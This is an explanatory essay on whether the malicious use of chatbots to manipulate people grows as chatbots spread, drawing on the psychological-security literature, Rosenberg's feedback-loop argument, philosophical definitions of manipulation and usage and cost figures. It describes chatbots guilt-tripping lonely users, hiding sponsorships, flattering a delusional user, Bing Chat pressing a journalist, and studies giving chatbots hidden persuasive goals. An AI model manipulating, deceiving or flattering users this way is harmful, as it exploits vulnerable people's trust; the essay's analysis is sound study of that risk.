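# Malicious use of chatbots to manipulate people: does the risk grow as chatbots spread and improve?

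## The argument and where it comes from

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write text by training on enormous amounts of it. People ask chatbots to draft letters and fix code, and also tell them about their marriages, illnesses and debts. Several researchers argue that the risk of somebody deliberately using chatbots to manipulate people grows as chatbots improve and as more people talk to them, more often and about more personal things. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgments, often with a hidden purpose, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that a person can weigh.

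Telephone fraud gives an idea of what these researchers have in mind. Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China*, describe calls to older people from criminals who posed as bank employees or friends and talked their victims through transferring their savings. Some of the callers were forced labourers in another country, and some were robots. Such a caller has a few minutes and whatever personal data the gang has obtained. Suppose a widower has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year. The service has on file what he said about his wife's death, his pension and his quarrel with his son, and one day the people who run it instruct the chatbot to steer him towards an investment that does not exist. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that someone listening to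 a used car salesman knows about the profit motive and can walk away. The widower may not recognise the chatbot's sales pitch, because it sounds like a trusted friend and that evening's conversation would look to him like all the others.

### How a chatbot works

The developer of a chatbot's underlying model trains it in two main stages. First, the developer adjusts the model on a vast body of text until it is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word. The model is then fluent, but it will continue a hateful pamphlet as readily as a recipe. Next, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Much of a commercial chatbot's good behavior comes from this human feedback, and a developer can apply more or less of it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat startled its first users in early 2023, the Cold Takes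 blog post *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk* guessed, without inside information, that Bing Chat had gone through less of this training than ChatGPT.

Most people use a model only through a product that an operator has set up. The operator chooses the model, gives the chatbot a name and a purpose, and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally does not see. A bank, for example, might instruct its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The user is whoever types or speaks to the chatbot. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but the two are often separate firms, and the user may know little about either. This division matters for the argument because an operator can change what a chatbot steers its users towards without changing the model or the interface.

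Memory works in a similar way. The model itself normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next. When a chatbot seems to remember earlier conversations, the service has stored them, or notes on them, and supplies that text along with the new question. Whoever controls the service also controls this store, which can become very intimate over months. In Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026), another printing of the same article, Lachman says hundreds of past conversations might contain parenting failures, health concerns, money troubles and requests for relationship advice.

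### The literature on psychological security

The broader claim took shape in a small field that studies the malicious use of AI. Evgeny Pashentsev, a Russian professor, dates the field to a talk he gave at a round table in the Russian foreign ministry in November 2018. He says in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that he was the first to systematically examine the link between misuse of AI and psychological security. An international research group formed in 2019 with Pashentsev as coordinator, and its members had published more than 40 journal articles by the end of 2021. He also surveyed experts twice, with 19 respondents from ten countries in 2021 and 25 from twelve countries in 2022.

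The field's main book is *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), which Pashentsev edited, with 23 contributors from 11 countries. Its publisher's summary mentions deepfakes (fabricated video, audio or images), the shaping of public agendas and software that reads emotions, but not chatbots. Several chapters cover one country each. In the chapter on Japan's "psychological domain", Bazarkina, Kolotaev, Pashentsev and Matyashova discuss a technologically advanced country that China and the United States, as rivals, both want as a partner. They expect that foreign actors and domestic interest groups may both misuse AI more as it improves and gets cheaper. Two longer works followed in 2024: the article on China, and *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, a report by the International Center for Social and Political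 Studies and Consulting on ten members of the association that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed.

These authors use "malicious use" for any intentional antisocial action with AI, open or hidden. Psychological security, in their usage, is the protection of individuals, groups and whole populations from negative psychological influences. They trace the idea to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that people look for safety and stability once they have met their basic physical needs. Pashentsev then sorts the threats to psychological security into three levels:

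1. People spread a false picture of AI. They may frighten the public with stories that robots will soon take every job, or inflate expectations until investors lose their money.
2. People use AI to attack something other than minds, for instance a power plant or a city's transport system. Panic may follow, but it is not the main aim.
3. People use AI chiefly to do psychological damage, above all by managing what a population perceives and believes. Pashentsev calls this the highest level.

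The first item stretches the term, because AI plays no direct part in such an attack, as Pashentsev himself notes. One campaign can also involve several levels. For example, terrorists could combine a physical attack with a psychological one by sending a drone into a crowd and then spreading the panic with AI-written messages.

Chatbots belong mainly at the third level, where the article on China discusses them directly after deepfakes. But the level depends on the attacker's aim, so the same technology also appears elsewhere in the scheme. The BRICS report assigns the second level to language models that criminals sell to one another for writing fraudulent emails. It places deepfakes that briefly deceive particular people on the border between the second and third levels, and deepfakes that influence mass audiences in the third. By that rule, the widower's chatbot would also fall on the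 border. The ranking reflects an interest in states and public opinion, and it does not show that ruining one person is a lesser harm.

### What these texts say about chatbots

The texts offer much argument but little evidence about chatbots in particular. Pashentsev and colleagues write that chatbots can already pose a real threat to psychological security and political stability. They support this with automated accounts that spread rumours about the coronavirus in early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. They also cite the safety document for GPT-4, in which OpenAI concedes that the model can rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, and a warning in the state-owned *China Daily* that ChatGPT could strengthen American propaganda. Their last example is 49 websites, in seven languages, that the monitoring company NewsGuard identified in April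 2023 as written wholly or mostly by language models.

Their most concrete case comes from Gansu province, where in May 2023 police detained a man who had used ChatGPT to rework news items into a false report that a train had killed nine road workers. The story appeared on 21 accounts and drew about 15,000 views. The man misused the chatbot as a writing tool, and his readers never talked to it. The websites and the coronavirus rumours also involve text written for a crowd, and none of the cases follows a person whom a chatbot misled in conversation. The authors claim that China may be at the centre of systematic campaigns of this kind, but concede that "specific facts in favor of this statement may become known much later".

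Pashentsev looks further ahead in the BRICS report. In its conclusion, which also appeared as the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, he forecasts that chatbots and lifelike avatars with an agenda will allow highly personalised manipulation of different audiences. His main example is CounterCloud, a system that one researcher built from widely available tools to write and spread disinformation automatically. It cost less than $400 a month to run and, according to its creator, produced convincing content 90% of the time, but the creator never released it on the open internet. CounterCloud shows that false articles have become cheap to produce, but not that a chatbot can win someone over in a dialogue. A product from VotivateAI, a firm close to the US Democratic Party, is more relevant because it holds telephone conversations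 with voters to influence them, and can make thousands of calls without a break. It is meant for ordinary election campaigns, though, and Pashentsev is inferring that hostile actors could use similar tools.

Pashentsev's assessments of what AI has already achieved are more cautious than his forecasts. In 2021 he listed eight advantages that AI gives to psychological operations and judged, on what he called a "qualitative and rather approximate assessment", that it had so far delivered only two: the volume of material and the speed of producing and spreading it. In the 2024 text he counts more as achieved, including new ways of obtaining data and predicting behaviour. The two advantages a manipulative chatbot would need most are the credibility of the material and the strength of its intellectual and emotional effect. He says nobody has yet put either into practice, although he expects better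 versions of existing technology to deliver them.

The claim that the danger grows over time is also a forecast. In the conclusion, Pashentsev attributes the increase he expects to more dangerous and more varied methods, "bigger audiences, and frequency of malicious impact on people". He gives no record of incidents over time, no count of victims and no measure of how strongly any message affected anyone.

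### Where the texts take sides

The library record for *The Palgrave handbook of malicious use of AI and psychological security* lists its editor, Pashentsev, as a professor and leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian foreign ministry. He is open about his politics in his writing. His introduction to the BRICS report uses the Russian government's term for the war in Ukraine, "special military operation", and describes NATO as a threat to all mankind. Writing about his second survey of experts, he blames the war on "NATO's aggressive advance to the East".

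This outlook also shapes the research. The article on China lists hostile Western comment on Chinese AI, including a 2019 speech by the financier George Soros, among the threats to China's psychological security. To document such hostility, Pashentsev and colleagues collected 496 Fox News articles about AI from March 2022 to February 2023 and had a language model score their tone. The model rated 86% of them negative and 14% neutral. But the negative share was above 80% for every country compared, including the United States, so the figures suggest that Fox News covers AI negatively in general and are not evidence of a campaign against China in particular.

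If a speech against a government's technology policy can qualify as an attack on psychological security, the category is too loose for counting attacks. The bias weakens the claim about chatbots less. A program's ability to mislead a lonely man does not depend on who started which war, and writers in NATO countries have similar worries. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns in *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* that governments watch the technological race but largely overlook what AI's persuasive power may do to societies. The American think tank RAND has treated delusions among chatbot users as a security problem. According to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, RAND found 49 documented cases of people who lost contact with reality after long exchanges with chatbots, about half of whom had earlier mental health conditions. This harm was unintended, so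 it is evidence only of a weakness that a hostile actor might try to exploit.

### Rosenberg's warning

Louis Rosenberg, an American pioneer of augmented reality at the company Unanimous AI, reached a similar conclusion through his work on advertising. He had filed a patent application on "conversational advertising" in 2005. In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) described how a system could use conversation to change a person's mind. The system tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to any resistance, and repeats the cycle. Rosenberg compares this with a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and turns the heating up or down until the house reaches the setting. A manipulative system steers the user in the same way towards a goal that a third party has chosen.

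Salespeople do much the same, as Rosenberg admits, but he worries about the combination of scale and individual attention. He compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at a crowd, and a conversational system to a "heat seeking missile" that corrects its course for each person. Such a system could also keep records and learn over time whether a given user is more easily swayed by facts, emotional appeals or appeals to insecurity. In an essay for Big Think, he writes that a corporate sponsor, a nation-state or a criminal might set the system's goal. He also recounts how Bing Chat told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and spent much of the next hour seemingly trying to get him to declare his love in return, even after he said that he was married. Nobody had instructed it to do this, and Rosenberg presents the episode as a problem that arose without ill intent.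 In that essay, he infers from this one reporter's experience that conversation affects people far more than older media do.

The 2023 paper contains no experiment on persuasion either. To show that AI can be strategic, Rosenberg cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego. He also expects webcams to let AI systems read fleeting facial expressions and pupil changes that no human salesperson could. But in Pashentsev's first survey, the British researchers Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay answered that commercial emotion-reading software relied on weak methods and that its claims to accuracy were suspect. The feedback loop does not depend on cameras, however, because a user's typed replies already reveal a good deal about which arguments are working.

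Rosenberg has since extended the argument to AI glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists seven ways a person is at a disadvantage against such a system, several of which also apply to an ordinary chatbot. The system may hold a profile of the user, while the user knows nothing real about the character they are talking to. It can draw on far more information than anyone could check mid-conversation. Users may defer to it because they believe it is smarter than they are. The platform can also record how a person reacted to each earlier attempt to manipulate them, while that person learns nothing in return, because the next friendly character may look like a stranger.

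### The five premises

Pashentsev worries mostly about populations and hostile states, Rosenberg mostly about single users and paying sponsors. Together they supply the parts of one argument, which rests on five premises:

1. **More people use chatbots, and for more personal matters.** This is the chatbot version of Pashentsev's "bigger audiences".
2. **Better chatbots change minds more effectively.** Rosenberg expects this from training in sales tactics and psychology, Pashentsev from more credible and more moving material.
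3. **Hostile actors can control chatbots or imitate them.** Pashentsev holds that useful products for business and entertainment are fairly simple to convert into tools of psychological influence.
4. **Influence builds up over repeated contact.** Rosenberg's system improves its grip on a person with every exchange. Pashentsev's remark about frequency is weaker, since many attempts need not add up to a larger effect.
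5. **Defences do not keep pace.** In 2022 Pashentsev complained that the European Union's AI Act had not yet passed its first reading in the European Parliament. Rosenberg, in *Worried About AI Consider Computers That Converse*, objected that the Act did not mention conversational AI directly.

The conclusion that the risk of deliberate manipulation grows over time depends on each of these premises to some degree. Without hostile control, chatbots might be popular and persuasive, but nobody would have turned them against their users. If chatbots couldn't change minds, a criminal who took one over would gain little more than an audience. If nobody confided in chatbots, there would be few people to reach. Some risk would remain even if influence never accumulated, because a single conversation can be enough to empty a bank account. But the widower's case, which took a year of evenings, depends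 on repeated contact.

A rough formula makes the dependence easier to see:

harm = N × h × e × a × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of people who talk to chatbots about things that matter to them, h the share of them whom a hostile actor reaches, e the average harm from one hostile conversation, a the multiplier for repeated contact (equal to 1 if influence does not build up), and d the share of the harm that defences prevent. If h or e is zero, so is the harm. To see how the harm can change over time, suppose that N doubles and e rises by half, while h and a stay the same. With unchanged defences, the harm triples. If defences go from preventing half of the harm to preventing five sixths over the same period, the harm ends at its original level. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rising number of users is not enough to answer the question, and why the fifth premise is about pace.

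The formula leaves out the effects its terms have on one another. A larger audience gives a fraudster more reason to invest in a chatbot, and when conversations are more personal, their records reveal more about users to anyone who later obtains them.

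## What counts as manipulation and what makes it malicious

To put numbers into that formula, researchers would have to decide which conversations are manipulative and which of those are malicious. Manipulation is not always malicious. A mother who makes her son feel guilty for not phoning manipulates him without wishing him harm. People can also act maliciously without manipulating anyone, as when a robber threatens someone with a knife.

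### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count both honest argument and manipulation as persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist either. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which offers no acceptable way to refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for honest argument, so two writers who disagree about whether chatbots persuade people may only be using the word differently.

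The table shows how someone might use each of the main kinds of influence to get the widower to put his savings into a particular fund.

| Kind | What it works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | His judgment, through honest reasons and evidence that he can examine | The chatbot sets out the fund's fees, returns and risks, and says who pays for the advice |
| Nudging | The way the options appear, while all of them stay open at much the same cost | The fund comes first in the list, with its box already ticked |
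| Manipulation | Weak points in his judgment | The chatbot remarks that his wife would hate to see their savings dwindle because he was too timid |
| Deception | His beliefs, by making them false | The chatbot says that the state guarantees the fund |
| Coercion | His options, by making refusal unbearable | The chatbot threatens to send his son everything he has said about him |

Rational persuasion can involve feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, because they make people afraid of something that is in fact frightening. But the listener must be able to weigh the reasons, so El-Sayed and colleagues don't count an argument as rational persuasion if it is in jargon the listener cannot follow.

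Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Other kinds don't need one. The remark about the widower's wife works through guilt and may even be true. Coercion differs from both because it leaves a person's reasoning intact. A blackmailed man understands his situation and can see that giving in is his least bad option. Nagging, sulking and threats to withdraw affection fall between manipulation and coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues count threats as a manipulative strategy, for example when a system threatens to end the conversation unless the user complies. Most people would ignore that, but for someone with no other company it may come close to coercion.

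Whether nudging counts as manipulation is less settled. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudges see nothing manipulative in choosing the wording deliberately, since the surgeon must put it one way or the other. The Stanford entry counters that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door still wrongs him.

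Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish nudging from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues instead list pre-set defaults and decoy options among persuasive mechanisms, and rate their risk of harm as intermediate. They accept that somebody has to arrange the options, but consider an arrangement manipulative when, for example, it uses a bias to hide the most relevant information or distract from it, which seems a sensible place to draw the line.

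### What makes influence manipulative

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford entry, proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. In his view, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Iago does this to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

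This account handles trickery well but not pressure. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging has no false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle took up the problem in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and his later solution is that pressure makes people act against their better judgment, so both pressure and trickery work by inducing a mistake. His original account also judges the target's state of mind by the manipulator's standards. Suppose a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. If he sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty, the account would not count him as a manipulator. A chatbot may have no standards of its own, so for chatbots it is more practical to ask whether the belief is false or the emotion unsuitable.

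*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It calls influence covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits chatbots closely because users normally can't see the system prompt or any profile the service keeps of them.

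But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes an office worker who wants a promotion and tries to get his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. In another example, an expert in online marketing recognises the baby advertisements that follow her around as she nears thirty, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that people who know what is going on have either faced pressure they could not resist, which is coercion, or given in to a bad reason, which is their own decision. That reply is plausible for the drinks but less convincing for the advertisements, since the woman was affected despite her expertise.

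Klenk's other objection matters more in practice. If manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices, and whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. Governments might then find it easier to lecture users about vigilance than to restrain the companies. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and does not care whether the method reveals any reasons for it. An operator who tells a chatbot to keep people talking by whatever works would fit this description without hiding anything. But the definition is so broad that it also counts parents as constantly manipulating their small children. Klenk accepts this because he does not use the word as a condemnation.

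A person can manipulate someone by saying only true things. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who sincerely believes in her pro-choice position and is discussing abortion with Bob. She deliberately withholds some true facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, because she thinks they would mislead him. Bob has no particular reason to expect her to do this. Although everything she says is accurate, Breakey thinks she wrongs him. Her method fails his "sunlight test" because it works only as long as Bob does not know about it. Breakey does not require people to mention everything. Anna may put her best arguments first and may run out of time, and nobody expects a salesman to list the merits of a competitor's car. These allowances do not excuse a chatbot that withholds facts while presenting itself as a neutral adviser.

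El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, want or do, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making as a result. The definition doesn't require intent or secrecy, so in principle an evaluator can apply it to a transcript. They concede that manipulative outputs are hard to tell apart from other outputs in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session, so neither label would fit the whole session.

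A workable definition for judging chatbots combines these ideas: manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, often with a hidden aim. The word "often" allows for Klenk's cases of open manipulation, and "weakening" covers people who keep reasoning, but less well.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the wrong a manipulator does simply by manipulating someone. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly, for example if someone persuades a friend to cook a child a nutritious meal and neither knows about the child's allergy. They argue that manipulation always does process harm, whatever the outcome.

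Their claim of a widespread consensus about process harm is a little too strong. Many philosophers hold that manipulation counts against an action even when something else outweighs it, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports dissent. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, because much of it just smooths over social awkwardness.

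Researchers measure different things depending on which of the two kinds of harm they study. Akbulut and colleagues measured both, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave a chatbot a goal hidden from its users. They measured process harm by counting how often its replies contained manipulative cues, and outcome harm by recording how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour, compared with others who had only read information cards. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the chatbot's success.

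In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch among 1,035 people who discussed everyday questions with a chatbot. The results of four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs moved. So a chatbot may change minds while rarely using recognisable tricks, or use many and fail. But a change of belief is only a proxy for harm, because people also change their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

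Each approach has practical limits. Developers can check for manipulative replies before they release a chatbot, but outcomes are harder to test in advance because they depend on the user. For example, advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can seriously harm people by letting it harm volunteers. But *e* in the formula is the average harm from one hostile conversation, which is an outcome, and counting guilt trips does not measure it.

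Rules also differ in whether they target manipulative methods or harmful results. A ban on manipulative methods covers a scam that failed and a guilt trip that wasted ten minutes of the user's time, while a ban on harmful results would cover neither but might catch honest advice that turned out badly. The European Union's AI Act leans towards results, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

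### Malice, commercial interest and accident

Malicious use means that someone uses an AI system intending to harm or exploit another person, or knowingly accepting that harm. The malice belongs to a human. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can manipulate anyone in the full sense, since it may not intend anything, but we can judge the people who build, configure and use chatbots without settling that question.

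In a fraud, the criminal intends both the influence and the victim's loss, while the developer of the underlying model may intend neither and be unaware of the fraud. In commercial influence, the company intends the influence but has no interest in the customer's loss. It wants a sale, a subscription or more of the user's attention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in chats or use AI sales agents on their websites. Selling is only one possible motive. Shen and colleagues gave their chatbot five kinds of hidden incentive, including making users dependent on it and getting personal data out of them. They also wrote a benevolent version of each, so a hidden aim need not be harmful.

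Some harmful influence is unintended. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a chatbot can become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Bengio and colleagues treat such effects, and the emotional dependence that some users develop, as unintended and separate from deliberate manipulation. The Stanford entry describes a case on the border between commercial and accidental influence, in which an algorithm tests many versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention. The designer wants the attention but doesn't choose the method, so the algorithm could settle on designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them.

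By the definition above, the use of a chatbot can become malicious even if its replies stay the same, because what the company knows can change. Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot, one offered as a friend or partner, for long conversations, and the chatbot learns by itself to act hurt when users leave. At this stage any harm is unintended. Six months later, support staff report that some users have stopped sleeping properly and no longer see their friends. If the managers change nothing because long conversations bring in money, they knowingly accept the harm, and the use has become malicious.

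That may seem harsh, since the makers of most widely used products know that their products will hurt somebody. A drug company accepts that some patients will suffer side effects, but it lists them on the leaflet so that patients can decide whether to take the risk. The companion's users can't make that choice if the company doesn't disclose the harm and the product works by weakening their judgment.

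A company that deliberately avoids finding out whether its chatbot manipulates people is harder to classify. It lacks the knowledge that malicious use requires, but it may still be manipulating people. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that wanting a result and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation, and Klenk's account suggests the same. Whether ignorance excuses the company depends on how much it suspects, and none of these definitions sets a threshold.

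An investigator can't tell from the conversations alone whether manipulation is malicious. The same transcript could come from a model that learned to manipulate by accident in training, or from an operator who noticed that behavior and chose the model because of it. To tell these cases apart, the investigator would need the system prompt, the company's internal messages or a record of who was paying whom.

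### Five cases

A fraudster sets up a chatbot that poses as an engineer working abroad. It befriends a woman over several weeks and then asks her to pay for an operation. This is deception, and it is malicious because the fraudster means to take her money. The use remains malicious even if she sees through the story and pays nothing. Under the strict hidden-influence view, she has then not been manipulated, so a count of successful manipulations would miss many attacks.

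If a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot and it replies that it will be lonely and that he always leaves when it needs him, the reply is manipulative even though he can see what the chatbot is asking for. If El-Sayed and colleagues are right that AI systems have no emotions, any guilt he feels is misplaced, whatever the operator thinks. Whether the reply is malicious depends on what the operator intended and knew. An operator who wrote such lines to keep subscribers is pursuing a commercial interest. If the lines emerged from training, they are an accident until the operator learns that they are harming people and leaves them in.

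An assistant that recommends a sponsor's phone without mentioning the sponsor also manipulates its user, though more mildly. Every fact it gives about the phone may be true, but the user asked for advice and had no reason to expect an advertisement, and the arrangement fails Breakey's sunlight test. With a clear label, the same recommendation would be ordinary advertising. Without one, it is dishonest even if the phone is the best one for that user, because he cannot take the sponsorship into account when judging the advice. The motive here is commercial, but the use would become malicious if the assistant instead recommended a loan that the operator knew the user could not repay.

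The fourth chatbot uses accurate facts to argue a man out of the belief that the moon landings were faked, much as researchers have had a chatbot do with other conspiracy theories. This is rational persuasion, and it is not malicious. It would still be rational persuasion if he changed his mind completely in ten minutes, because the method defines it, not the size of the effect. But if the chatbot had instructions to suppress any true detail that might encourage his doubts about the landings, it would be doing to him what Anna did to Bob. If its goal were covert, the classification would depend on the definition used. Akbulut and colleagues require rational persuasion to have a transparent aim, while El-Sayed and colleagues do not. It is therefore safest for an operator to tell the man what the chatbot is for.

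In the last case, a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbours are sending her messages through the lights in their windows. The chatbot praises her for noticing what others miss and helps her decode the messages. Its replies would count as manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which includes outputs that reinforce a belief by misrepresenting information. On Klenk's account, they would count only if somebody was aiming at an effect on her. "Unintended harmful influence" is a more accurate description than "malicious manipulation", because nobody wanted her to believe this and, so far, nobody knows that she does. She may still come to more harm than the woman who saw through the engineer or the man who bought the sponsor's phone.

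## More users: does exposure to hostile chatbots grow?

More people are talking to chatbots, and probably about more personal matters. This is the argument's first premise, but whether these changes create more victims depends on how hostile actors reach people.

### How many people use chatbots

ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 700 million in July, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI counted 900 million in February 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1 billion by July. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion at the end of September, three times the February 2025 number. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, still put the total slightly above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people paying.

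Google's Gemini app has grown almost as fast. It had 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and more than 650 million that October, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). A year later it had passed 1 billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google's and OpenAI's figures can't simply be added together, because many people use both products and Google counts monthly users while OpenAI counts weekly ones.

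Percentage growth in users is already slowing. ChatGPT's audience more than doubled in the year to February 2026 but grew by only about a third in the following ten months. It could double twice more, to 4.8 billion, but a third doubling would exceed the world's population. Much of the remaining room for growth is in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where Bengio and colleagues think adoption is probably still below 10% in many countries. If the risk keeps rising for decades, the increase will eventually have to come from something other than more users.

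Most of these people don't have nightly conversations with a chatbot, as the widower does. In July 2025 ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, or fewer than four a day. Companion chatbots have a much smaller audience. Bengio and colleagues put it at "tens of millions" in February 2026, which is too rough to calculate a growth rate from.

### How much of the use is personal

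People also confide in general chatbots. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, cite estimates that between 2% and 24% of use is for companionship, emotional support or relationship advice, and they believe the share is rising. If the same percentages applied to people rather than use, they would represent 24 million to 288 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. The high estimate is twelve times the low one, whereas the number of weekly users has only tripled since early 2025. Uncertainty about what people use chatbots for is therefore a bigger obstacle to estimating the risk than uncertainty about how many people use them.

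Part of the gap comes from what researchers count. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reports that 77% were requests for information, practical guidance or help with writing. That suggests personal talk is a small share of conversations, but the share of people who ever confide in a chatbot could be larger. If a woman has 50 conversations with a chatbot in a week, 49 about spreadsheets and one about her marriage, only 2% of her conversations are personal. A survey of whether people ever confide in a chatbot would still count her among those who do.

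The categories are also hard to separate. A man who asks for help wording an apology to his son has made a writing request and told the chatbot about a family quarrel. "Companionship" is narrower than "emotional support", and both are narrower than "advice about other people". How much personal use researchers find also depends on whom they ask, since users of companion apps will report more of it than office workers.

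The share of people who confide in chatbots matters more for the risk of manipulation than the share of conversations in which they do, because one frank conversation about debts may be enough to show a hostile operator where someone is vulnerable. The higher estimates may therefore be more relevant here. Dohnány and colleagues note that people are turning to chatbots for support at a time of widespread isolation and long waits for therapy. They are concerned with unintended harm, but their observation suggests that the people who confide most may have fewer friends or professionals to notice if something goes wrong.

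### What a long conversation costs

As the audience has grown, chatbots have become much cheaper to run. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the steepest falls were so recent that they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold, and the website Live in the Future estimates about 10-fold.

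Even the slowest of these rates changes what a patient fraudster can afford. Developers charge operators by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In early 2026, according to Live in the Future, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model cost $0.40 per million tokens of output, and its best model at the time, GPT-5.2, cost $14. Suppose the widower's chatbot writes him 3,000 words every evening. That is about 4,000 tokens a day, or roughly 1.5 million a year, which would cost about 60 cents with the small model and $20 with the best one. The operator also pays for the model to reread the conversation before each reply, which could multiply the bill several times. A human caller who spent half an hour with him every evening would cost over $900 a year at an assumed wage of $5 an hour.

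The saving changes who is worth targeting. If a year of conversation costs $20 and a successful fraud brings in $2,000, the fraudster breaks even when one target in 100 pays. If the cost falls to $2, one in 1,000 is enough. It then makes sense to try people who will probably refuse or who have little money. Further price cuts matter less and less, though, because once conversation costs almost nothing, the fraudster's main expense is finding people to talk to.

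### From users to victims

A simpler version of the earlier formula counts people instead of total harm:

people harmed = users × share who meet a hostile chatbot × chance that it succeeds

The last term includes the effects of repeated contact and of any defences that work during the conversation. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Users | Share exposed | Chance of harm if exposed | People harmed |
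|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Users double | 2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| Users double, exposed share halves | 2 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Users double, hostile chatbots succeed a quarter as often | 2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 500 |

Doubling the users doubles the harm only if the other two terms stay the same, and whether they do depends on the kind of attack. A gang with the staff and accounts to approach 100,000 people a year will still approach 100,000 if the number of chatbot users doubles, so the share of users exposed halves and the number of victims stays the same. The gang's targets don't need to use chatbots themselves. The woman who met the false engineer may never have opened ChatGPT and may have thought she was writing to a man.

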